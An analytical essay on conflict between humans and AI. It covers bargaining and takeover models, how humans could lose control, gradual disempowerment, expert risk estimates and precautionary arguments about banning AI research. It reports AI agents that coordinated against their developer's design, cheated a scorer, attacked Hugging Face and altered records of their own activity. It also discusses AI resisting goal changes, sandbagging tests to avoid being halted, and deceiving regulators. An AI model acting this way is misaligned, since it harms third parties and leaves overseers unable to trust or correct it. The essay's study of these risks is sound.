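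Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be switched off would help only if the AI believed that humans would keep honouring it, and Salib and Goldstein see no way to make that promise credible. Such a right also benefits the AI only at humans' expense.

One proposal would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them, as corporations can. Humans might, for example, supply computing power in return for a cancer treatment. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, since nobody would be left to sue, but courts could enforce billions of small bargains. Each side would then lose a valuable trading partner by destroying the other.

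If future trade were worth another 2,500 to each side, mutual peace would be worth 5,500 to each, while a surprise attack would still be worth only 5,000 to the attacker. Neither side would then want to attack a peaceful partner. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking (1,000 instead of 0), so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

Fearon's example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, gives a reason for caution. Repeated dealings can't restrain them, because whoever is killed can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein's proposal avoids this objection only if the survivor would be worse off without the trade. They acknowledge that rights would not solve every problem, and they argue that human work could stay valuable even if AI became better at everything, because AI labour might be too valuable to use on some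 tasks.

### When a takeover would pay

A simpler model leaves out bargaining altogether. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines an AI that earns one unit of reward in each period until humans switch it off. It can comply, or it can pay a cost *C* to seize control and remove the risk of shutdown for good. If *s* is the chance of shutdown in each period and *γ* is the weight the AI gives to the next period relative to the present one, then

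value of complying = 1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *s*))

value of takeover = *γ* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*.

With a discount factor of *γ* = 0.99 and a shutdown risk of *s* = 0.01, complying is worth 50.25 to the AI and takeover is worth 99 − *C*, where *C* is the cost of takeover, so the AI gains by seizing control if *C* is below 48.75. With *γ* = 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, it gains only if *C* is below about 3.74. An AI with *γ* = 0.5 would not attempt a takeover even if it cost nothing and the risk of shutdown were 50%. Saklakov concludes that peace is stable only if a takeover would leave the AI worse off, because humans who expected a takeover would try to switch the AI off first.

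The result depends heavily on his assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If takeovers succeeded half the time and failure meant immediate shutdown, an attempt would be worth at most 49.5 in the first example, and complying would be better even if trying had no other downside. Good security could therefore deter an AI whose goals remained dangerous. The model also does not allow for a deal in which humans promise fewer shutdowns in return for cooperation, so it explains why an AI might want to escape control but not why the two sides would fail to bargain.

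### Why a peaceful deal could still leave humans worse off

Peace might not protect people's standard of living. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) compares a peaceful bargain with life before AI, whereas most earlier work compared it with war. People who accept a bargain to avoid war could still be worse off than they were before AI.

In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people may still leave them resources because it needs what they supply or because they could harm it if bargaining fails. A deal can keep people as well off as before only if these two kinds of leverage together exceed the share of resources they need. Suppose they need 20%. If the AI would lose 15% of its output without them and they could destroy another 10%, such a deal is possible. If better robots cut the AI's dependence to 5%, people's leverage falls to 15%, and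 the AI would reject any such deal.

The gains from trade shrink as AI needs people less, which is a serious problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Mohseni points to American horses and mules, whose numbers fell steeply once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Economic growth might reduce the share of resources that humans need, but an AI that neither needed nor cared about humans would have no reason to leave them even a small share.

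Mohseni assumes without proving that AI will become less dependent on people and harder for them to harm. He also accepts that an AI able to get what it wants without taking people's resources could leave them alone. His claim that AI would need almost perfect alignment depends on a further assumption, that its desire for resources has no limit.

He finds that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI may gain by performing badly on tests, even if its goals are harmless. Laws that restrict models above a certain level of ability, such as the proposed SAFE AI Act, could create this incentive. A limit on training compute would not, because inspectors can check it without the model's cooperation.

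### How much depends on the assumptions

All these models apply only to AI systems whose goals last. A chatbot that cares only about finishing its current task resembles Saklakov's short-sighted agent, which never finds a takeover worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals. These results are reason to take the possibility of lasting goals seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that a plan would survive for years and pass from one AI system to its successor.

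The models also usually treat AI as one actor. Goldstein thinks AI systems could learn to act together through small joint projects, such as strikes, before forming anything like a government. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that many systems can take part in one operation, but not that they would share long-term aims. AI systems with different designs and owners might find it harder to cooperate, and some might side with humans.

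Having many AI systems does not reliably protect humans. Mohseni considers a population in which friendly systems leave humans a share of resources and hostile ones keep everything. If the friendly systems give up 20%, and monitors catch half of the hostile ones and take 30% of their resources, the hostile systems lose only 15% on average, so they would grow faster and gradually take over.

Humans don't act as a single party. If an AI needs computer chips and several groups compete to supply them, each group may get little for its cooperation. If one company controlled the supply, it could do very well while everyone else lost out.

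A conflict also requires something worth fighting over. Computing power and energy are plausible candidates, because an AI could use them for almost any goal. But an AI with modest needs might prefer a small, secure supply to a risky fight for everything, which would widen the range of peaceful deals.

The models mostly leave out third parties, who could make the biggest difference. Courts enforce bargains between people who distrust each other, and a government or a coalition of other AI systems might enforce one between humans and an AI. The enforcer would have to be strong enough to punish the AI even after the AI had improved. If the enforcer were an AI, people would have to trust that AI instead.

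A more basic objection is that a much weaker side gains little from bargaining. Goldstein limits his argument to roughly human-level AI for this reason, observing that models of conflict don't apply to people stepping on anthills. If humans had a 2% chance of winning a stake of 100 and could impose a cost of only 1 on the AI, the most they could get by bargaining would be 3. Whether AI could become that much stronger is a separate question.

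### Preventive war between states

The three-round example also works with a country about to develop superintelligence in place of the AI and a rival country in place of humans. The leading country could promise to share the benefits, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it had a decisive military advantage. Its rival might therefore prefer to attack before that happens, perhaps by sabotaging data centres. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a strike meant to prevent a shift in power.

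A rival government that saw superintelligence as a race with a single winner, as Trump does, would have a stronger motive for such an attack. Private information also increases the risk, because satellite photographs of a data centre can't show which algorithms it runs.

Nuclear weapons reduce the incentive to attack by making war far more destructive, and a government might doubt that superintelligence was close enough to justify the risk. If both countries halted AI research and each could trust the other to comply, the halt would prevent the shift in power. If only one country halted, it could decline sooner.

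### What lawful access changes

A law on public access to AI would raise some of the numbers in the bargaining model and lower others. Widespread use makes people depend on AI, so they would lose more by fighting it. In the first example, if the humans' losses from fighting rose from 10 to 50, they would be less willing to attack, but the smallest share they would accept would also fall from 60 to 20. An AI that ran banks and power stations might also be harder to switch off, which would reduce the humans' chance of winning.

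Lawful use can also make peace more likely, because it gives people more experience of what AI systems can do and allows the trade that Salib and Goldstein rely on. A ban on public access would forbid most of that trade. The theory doesn't show which of these effects would be larger, so it only weakly supports the premise that lawful access leads to conflicts between humans and AI.

The commitment problem would remain in either case. If developers kept improving AI privately, the humans' chance of winning could still fall from 0.7 to 0.3, and the AI's promises would be no easier to enforce. Limits on training or research address the commitment problem more directly because they can slow the shift or keep it small. In the three-round example, peace is possible if the humans' later chance of winning stays at 0.45 or above.

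Such limits also do much less harm if people adopt them before any AI can resist, because people would then lose some of AI's benefits but would not have to fight a war. But the case for them depends on AI systems acquiring lasting goals that conflict with human interests. If the limits were temporary, the same shift in power would begin when they ended, unless people had by then made AI safer or its commitments enforceable.

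## Would humans lose a conflict with AI?

Humans would probably win a fight against the AI systems of late 2026, which rely on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Nobody knows whether humans would beat a superintelligence. They could also lose control of society to AI without any fight.

### Three ways of losing

In a sudden defeat, AI would seize or destroy so much within days or weeks that humans could not recover. A long struggle would be more like a civil war, with years of sabotage and disputed territory. In a gradual loss of influence, people would willingly hand over work and decisions until they could no longer take them back.

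| | Sudden defeat | Long struggle | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability AI would need | Far above human level in planning, science or hacking | Roughly human level, in large numbers | Good and cheap enough to replace people in most work |
| Shared aims among AI systems | One system and its copies could be enough | Enough cooperation to keep fighting | None |
| Access to physical resources | Weapons, laboratories or vital services at the moment of attack | A lasting supply of power, chips and machines | Whatever its owners give it |
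| Survival without human labour | Necessary soon after victory, unless some people keep working | Necessary unless some people help | Unnecessary at first |
| What humans hold | The chance to notice preparations and switch systems off | Power stations, chip factories, territory and numbers | Votes, laws, property and spending power |

Control of electricity gives humans much less of an advantage once they depend on AI. Their advantage in numbers isn't secure either, because software is easy to copy. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, argues that AI no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by rivalling it in population and resources. A rough calculation shows how large an AI population could become. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and generating text takes about two. Chips that trained a model on 30 trillion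 tokens in 100 days could therefore generate about 90 trillion in the next 100 days. If a digital worker needed a million tokens a day, those chips could run 900,000 workers. The real number would be lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. Increasing it would also require more chips, which humans still make.

### The case for a sudden defeat

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that humans would lose to a superintelligence. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews their reasoning. They say that nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, and that training a system to succeed also makes it act as though it wants things, as a chess program acts as though it wants to keep its queen. Those goals may not be the ones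 its developers intended, just as evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, but people ended up craving ice cream.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence with strange goals to have little use for people. It could think thousands of times faster than a human, copy itself in minutes, and use science that humans have not discovered. They compare humans fighting it to cavalry from 1825 fighting a modern army.

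The comparison assumes that the AI already has the equivalent of modern weapons. A few modern officers sent back to 1825 without equipment would know more about war than anyone there, but the cavalry would still defeat them. Kraus similarly objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's main story, an AI called Sable escapes its developer, starts a pandemic and builds microscopic, self-copying factories. Kraus points out that people could have stopped it at several stages, for example by protecting the model's weights, securing biological laboratories, or investigating when it began to reason in a language nobody could read.

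Fast thinking also doesn't make experiments run faster. Suppose human scientists would need ten years to develop a new weapon, with five spent thinking and five waiting for experiments. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would still need just over five years. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would use simulations, extract more from existing data, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. If it could avoid nine-tenths of the waiting, it would need about six months. Kraus accepts that very large speed-ups are possible but doubts that they would make such inventions easy, particularly for an AI only moderately better than humans.

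Yudkowsky and Soares also think humans would get no useful practice at controlling a dangerous AI, because methods that work on an AI weak enough to test safely might fail on one that could kill everyone. Kraus replies that this assumes a sharp jump in ability. If AI improves in smaller steps, developers can use each generation to make the next one safer, and they should see some failures while these are still survivable. The case for a sudden defeat is therefore strongest if recursive self-improvement is very fast.

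### Whether AI could manage without people

Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* discusses AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI, which could keep growing its own population without human labour. It would need robots to run mines, factories and power plants. If a plague killed every human, self-sufficient AI would carry on, while today's AI would stop as equipment failed and fuel ran out.

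An AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself, as AI Impacts points out. An AI that plans ahead therefore has a reason to keep people alive, but it could still take control and force some of them to maintain the power stations. The AI's dependence on humans also offers no protection if it plans badly. Humans would lose this leverage once AI became self-sufficient, although Mohseni cites Barnett's opposing argument that an AI that didn't need humans would also have less reason to harm them.

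A long struggle could begin before AI was self-sufficient. Goldstein notes that most wars today are civil wars and argues that AI systems could fight one without a government. Loosely coordinated systems might disrupt a country as guerrillas do, and states with weak institutions would be most at risk. If the AI side won in one such state, it could use the territory to fight other states.

A hostile AI would need ways to act physically. Researchers at RAND warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of hostile AI. They also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practices could reduce the danger if properly applied. Governments could require these practices without restricting AI research.

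### How hard it would be to cause extinction

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND spent part of 2025 trying to work out how AI could kill every human. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Vermeer describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

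An AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. Disease is a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but an AI might make the whole planet uninhabitable with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, if it could organise their production on a huge scale without anyone stopping it.

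Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to continue after society collapsed. The team did not rule out someone building such an AI, perhaps by accident.

The findings are good evidence that human extinction would not be easy and would take more than a single mistake. They are weaker evidence that humans would win a conflict, because a side can lose a war without dying out. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry, and could turn some people against others or take centuries. This objection is persuasive about what could happen after humans lost, but it assumes that the AI has already won, which RAND's four requirements make harder.

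### Whether AI systems would check one another

Kraus suggests that billions of capable AI agents might exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and that some could help humans stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents might cooperate with one another and exclude humans.

The safety gained from having many AI systems depends on how many hostile ones it takes to win. Suppose there are ten equally powerful systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being hostile. If a takeover requires at least six hostile systems, the risk is only about 0.015%. If one is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If all ten are copies of one model and are either all hostile or all friendly, the risk is 10% in both cases. Using different designs therefore protects humans only if the friendly systems can stop a hostile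 one in time.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far that agents can cooperate against their developer's wishes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent working at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability, each meant to work alone. Flaws in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents with those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

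The agents were surprisingly well organised. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their work. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They had a simple reason to cooperate, because they faced the same automated scorer and could all use the same trick. All the agents came from one company, so the case is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

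An AI system can do serious damage in pursuit of a trivial goal. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Nothing in its account suggests that they wanted to defeat humans or gain lasting power, so calling this a war would be misleading. They also seem to have misunderstood the test, since the check they tried hardest to get round apparently did not exist. Many of the agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assignment, though at least one recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part.

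The activity declined after many agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many stopped at the same time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could presumably have switched the agents off at any time, but people can't use that advantage if they don't know an attack is happening.

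The incident was also difficult to investigate. Some agents had altered records of their own activity, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The investigators had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents were often unreliable. The investigation also missed a small part of the relevant communication, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR said any important redactions were marked. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training encouraged the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

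One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The incident justifies much closer monitoring of agents inside laboratories. But it is weaker evidence about who would win a war, because the agents faced no organised human resistance and did not have to keep themselves running.

### Losing without a fight

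Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control even if no AI system were hostile and AI systems did not cooperate with each other. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

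If AI did most of the work, both sources would weaken. Wages have made up about 60% of American economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Businesses mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. Mohseni cites economists who find that once machines can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If $5 of computing could do a day's legal work, a lawyer could hardly charge more for it.

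People might not notice the danger, because they could remain well off. Suppose workers earn 60 of the 100 units of income in an economy. If the economy grows tenfold while their share falls from 60% to 6%, they still earn 60 units, but businesses have much less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the price of land also rose tenfold, the same wages would buy only a tenth as much of it. Absolute disempowerment begins when people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is still growing.

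Governments could change in a similar way. They have educated citizens and extended political rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, and used AI for administration and defence, would need its citizens' cooperation much less. Harmful ideologies have also had a natural limit, because a movement that destroys its followers eventually dies out, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without any human followers.

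These changes could reinforce one another. A company that replaced its staff with AI could spend the extra profit on lobbying against limits on automation. A rival that kept people in charge might be slower and lose customers, so even managers who disliked automation would have reason to adopt it. Aligning each AI system with its owner would not solve this problem, since the owners' incentives drive it.

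Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People who lose work or influence can strike, protest and elect different governments. He cites the historian Roland, who says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. AI's importance in the November elections fits his argument. He also thinks that fear or hope about superintelligence could cause upheaval before it exists, so open social conflict may be more likely than a gradual, peaceful loss of power.

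Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance but think AI's growing influence over politics and culture could make it harder to organise. Jedlička is probably right that people would object, but it is less clear whether they would do so while governments still needed their taxes and employers still needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues do not give a date after which resistance would be too late, and they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

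### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked separate groups differently worded questions about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question in a 2022 tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

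| Respondents | Outcome they judged | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

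The averages in the researchers' survey were between 14% and 19%, higher than the medians, because some people gave very high estimates. Goldstein says the survey shows that the median researcher put the chance at 10% or more, but this was true for only one of the three wordings of the question. Yudkowsky's estimate is far above the usual range. According to Kraus, he once told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI.

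The 10% figure is a reason to treat all these numbers cautiously, because small changes in wording evidently affect the answers a great deal. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind, yet the researchers' median was twice as high when the question mentioned loss of control.

None of the questions covered who would win if a conflict began. Of two people who both give a 5% chance of catastrophe through conflict, one might think that conflict is 50% likely and humans would lose one time in ten, while the other might think that conflict is 10% likely and humans would lose half the time. The first person has more reason to work on preventing conflict, and the second has about as much reason to improve human defences.

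### Whether wide access changes the odds

The risk of a sudden defeat depends mainly on the most capable AI in existence, which is usually inside a laboratory before anyone outside can use it. A ban on public access would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test.

In a long struggle, wide access to AI could help either side. AI would be in more machines and have more human helpers, since some people would be attached to the systems they used or dependent on them. More defenders would also have their own AI. Karnofsky raises the possibility that wide access would create a balance of power. That is more plausible if people use several independent models than if nearly everyone uses one company's. With one company's models, a single flaw could disable most of the defenders' systems or turn those systems against them.

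Access to AI matters most to the risk that humans lose influence gradually, because that risk comes from the use of AI throughout the economy and government. If a law barred only the general public from using AI, firms and governments could keep replacing workers and civil servants with it. Citizens would have less influence and no advanced AI of their own to help them examine official decisions. Limits on how employers and governments use AI would address this danger more directly than a ban on public access or research.

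## Does the precautionary principle support a ban?

The precautionary principle supports acting on advanced AI before anyone has proved it dangerous, but most versions of the principle favour a pause with conditions over a permanent ban on research. The answer depends largely on whether a ban could itself lead to a catastrophe.

Three policy options differ in how much they restrict AI development. With no restriction, developers would continue as they do now. Under a conditional pause, they would stop training more capable frontier models until they met stated safety requirements. Under a permanent research ban, nobody could lawfully work on making AI more capable, whatever people later learned about safety.

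### The weak and strong forms

Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* is the best-known example of the weak form. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. If the same rule applied to AI, a government could not refuse to act merely because experts disagree about the danger. But compulsory testing, a pause and a ban could all satisfy the rule, although a permanent ban would be harder to justify as "cost-effective" if a pause would protect people equally well at a lower cost.

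A meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, produced a stronger form of the principle in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, reports in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) that the 32 participants included scientists, activists and treaty negotiators. They placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public. The strictest versions of this form forbid an activity until its proponents prove it safe.

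In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) calls the weak form a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before acting. He objects that the strong form forbids every option, because restrictions carry risks too and nobody can prove any option safe. Unrestricted AI might escape human control, a pause might let a less careful developer take the lead, and a ban might prevent the discovery of a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic.

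Sunstein thinks the strong form of the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, so deaths caused by AI would probably trouble them more than deaths that a banned AI would have prevented. Some philosophers reply that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel rejects this defence in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* because passing a law is also an act, and the government is responsible for any harm the law causes.

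The Wingspread participants also called for examining all the alternatives, including no action. This makes their statement less one-sided than the version Sunstein attacks, but they did not explain how to choose when every alternative is risky.

Sunstein also describes two intermediate versions, from the law professor Richard Stewart, that don't require a ban on research. The first keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Scher and colleagues reason this way when they argue for conservative limits on AI because nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities. The second requires the best available safeguards unless the activity's proponents show that it poses no appreciable risk.

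### Whether a ban could end in catastrophe

Sunstein's objection is serious only if a ban has realistic dangers of its own. According to Hopster, a philosopher who has written on precaution and climate change, scholars broadly agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm. In fairness, this test should apply to the dangers of a ban as well as to those of AI.

One danger of a ban is that a less careful developer builds superintelligence first. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on a 2023 debate about pausing AI, reports Nora Belrose's prediction that illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad and that the least cautious researchers would join laboratories in countries without a pause, possibly working remotely. If one of these groups built an uncontrollable superintelligence, the ban would have led to the disaster it was meant to prevent. This danger is realistic if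 only one country imposes a ban, but less so if all the leading countries do, since a secret laboratory with few chips would probably advance slowly.

A ban might also leave people without AI that could prevent other disasters. The essay's author puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without advanced AI ends in catastrophe or severe decline within a century at more than 50%. These are one person's guesses, and they don't measure the same thing, because people could recover from economic and political decline. But the comparison shows why the length of a restriction matters. A one-year pause would give up little of the protection that AI might provide over a century, while a permanent ban would give up nearly all the protection that existing models can't provide. The author thinks short, well-designed pauses could greatly improve the chance that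 AI goes well.

Enforcement could also become oppressive. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers, so a permanent ban would have to cover more of them each year. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, warned that an indefinite pause would either collapse or need increasingly harsh international pressure. The essay calls fears of a world dictatorship silly, because treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they are ineffective, and voters would not accept a ban that affected their own laptops. That is a good reason to doubt the most extreme scenario, but if voters won't tolerate strict enforcement, a careless developer is more likely to evade the ban.

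### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

Maximin is a rule for decisions in which people don't know the probabilities. They compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another rule, minimax regret, compares how far each option could fall short of the best available result, and selects the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. These invented values show how the rules can disagree about AI:

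| Option | If advanced AI would be safe | If it would be disastrous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | −100 | −100 | 90 |
| Conditional pause | 60 | −20 | −20 | 40 |
| Permanent research ban | −10 | −10 | −10 | 110 |

The ban is the best option under maximin because its worst outcome is only −10, but the pause is best under minimax regret because the ban would forgo 110 units if AI turned out to be safe.

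The result for maximin depends on the ban working. If a less careful developer could still cause the disaster despite the ban, the ban's worst outcome would also be −100, and maximin would favour the pause. If the pause could fail in the same way, all three options would have the same worst outcome and would rank equally under maximin. Even cutting the chance of disaster from 10% to 1% would not count in the ban's favour, because maximin ignores probabilities.

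The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts maximin to cases where it is more plausible. As Steel reports, he recommends a precaution when it meets four conditions:

1. Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
2. The precaution is sure to avoid the catastrophe.
3. It costs very little.
4. Any alternative might lead to catastrophe.

A permanent research ban clearly fails the third condition and probably fails the second. A short conditional pause comes closer to meeting the condition on cost, but it might not work either. Whether the first condition is met is debatable, because experts do estimate AI risk, but their estimates vary greatly with the wording of the question.

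A precaution that fails Gardiner's test is not necessarily wrong, because he meant the test to identify only the clearest cases. Steel objects that these cases are too easy. Almost any sensible rule would lead us to adopt a measure that sacrifices little and is certain to prevent a catastrophe. The test is therefore of little use for AI, where every serious option either sacrifices a lot or is unreliable.

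### Keeping the precaution in proportion

Steel, who writes about environmental policy, tries to answer Sunstein's objection without limiting the principle to easy cases. He starts from the rule that uncertainty should not be a reason for failing to act against serious threats. Anyone applying the principle must then specify how much evidence is enough, what harm matters, and which precaution follows. The precaution must also be consistent, meaning that the same standards of evidence and harm do not count against it, and efficient, meaning that it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

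If the standard is to ban any activity that might cause a catastrophe, an AI ban fails the consistency test, because the ban might cause one too. A stricter standard could require some scientific evidence of the danger. Supporters of a ban could then cite the attack on Hugging Face and experiments in which AI systems resisted changes to their goals. Opponents would need comparable evidence that a ban would lead to catastrophe, and so far they mostly have predictions. A research ban might therefore pass the consistency test under the stricter standard, especially if many countries adopted the ban together.

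A research ban would still have difficulty with efficiency. Steel's approach favours a conditional pause on training if it protects people equally well, because a pause gives up less. Supporters of a ban would have to show that better algorithms would soon make limits on training ineffective. Even that would justify restricting only the research that weakens those limits, and only for as long as the danger lasted.

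Some forms of enforcement would probably fail the consistency test. Steel suggests the principle might be unable to justify pre-emptive war. Bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centre to prevent an AI catastrophe could start a nuclear war, which is itself a realistic catastrophe.

Less burdensome precautions need less evidence to justify them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours a global halt that could last decades. But it acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for this, and mainly recommends that they build an "Off Switch", meaning the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI development. Someone who doubts that a halt is necessary now could still support building that ability in case a halt is needed later.

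### Risks of total ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues reject weighing costs against benefits when an activity could cause total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. They want near-certainty that such an activity is safe before anyone goes ahead, though they accept cost-benefit comparisons for local, recoverable harms. On this basis they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, but they consider the possible harm from nuclear energy more limited.

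Part of their argument is that small risks add up over many attempts, as they do over many users of a dangerous model. A risk of one in 10,000 per attempt becomes a risk of about 63% over 10,000 attempts. If each new frontier model carried a 1% risk of ruin, fifty models would carry a total risk of about 40%. A pause that only delayed the models would not change this figure.

But the risk could fall with each new model. If researchers used the pause to develop methods that halved the risk each time, starting at 1%, the total risk could never exceed 2%. Repeated attempts therefore do not always make ruin inevitable, though a 2% risk would still not satisfy Taleb and colleagues, who want near-certainty of safety.

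Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is permanent and so effectively an infinite loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But if a ban could also end in ruin, this reasoning cannot show that the option with the smaller risk is better, because a 10% chance of an infinite loss and a 0.1% chance of one both have an infinite expected loss. A natural fix is to choose the option with the lowest total chance of ruin. A ban that cut the risk from AI from 5% to 1% would then be worthwhile if it added a 2% risk from other disasters, but not if it added 5%. That comparison requires the uncertain probabilities that Taleb and colleagues hoped to avoid.

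The ruin argument also applies only to AI that could plausibly cause ruin. It might support a ban on developing superintelligence, but it does not support banning AI because of fraud, lost jobs or poor teaching, which are serious but recoverable harms.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Version | No restriction | Conditional pause | Permanent research ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak form | Rejected if doubt is the only reason for it | Allowed if cost-effective | Allowed only if nothing cheaper works as well |
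| Strong form | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Gardiner's conditions | Rejected if some precaution meets all four | Closest if short, but not sure to work | Not met, mainly because of the cost |
| Steel's tests | Rejected if the evidence of danger is good enough | Usually favoured | Favoured only if no cheaper measure works |
| Taleb and colleagues' argument | Rejected where ruin is possible | Acceptable if it ends only with near-certainty of safety | Favoured if the ban cannot itself cause ruin |

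The ruin argument makes the strongest case for a permanent ban, but even there a sufficiently strict pause seems to offer the same protection while leaving open the chance of benefiting from AI later. The best objection to a pause is that officials might end it by mistake. *Pause For Thought* discusses the possibility that an AI with hidden goals could deceive its regulators into thinking it safe. Someone who expects that an AI could fool every future test in this way has a reason to prefer a ban with no built-in end. But that is a confident prediction about research nobody has done yet, and a later parliament could also repeal a ban by mistake.

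### Who has to prove what

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* in effect puts the burden of proof on developers. One reason is that they know most about their own systems. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper on AI and human extinction, finds the same reasoning in a judge's dissent in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests. The paper concedes that international law does not generally reverse the burden of proof. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach.

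Governments have firmer legal ground if they *choose* to be cautious. In an asbestos case, the World Trade Organization's appeal body accepted that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists when setting health policy. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also argues that states have a duty to regulate AI and should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harms. That argument supports licensing releases much more directly than it supports banning research.

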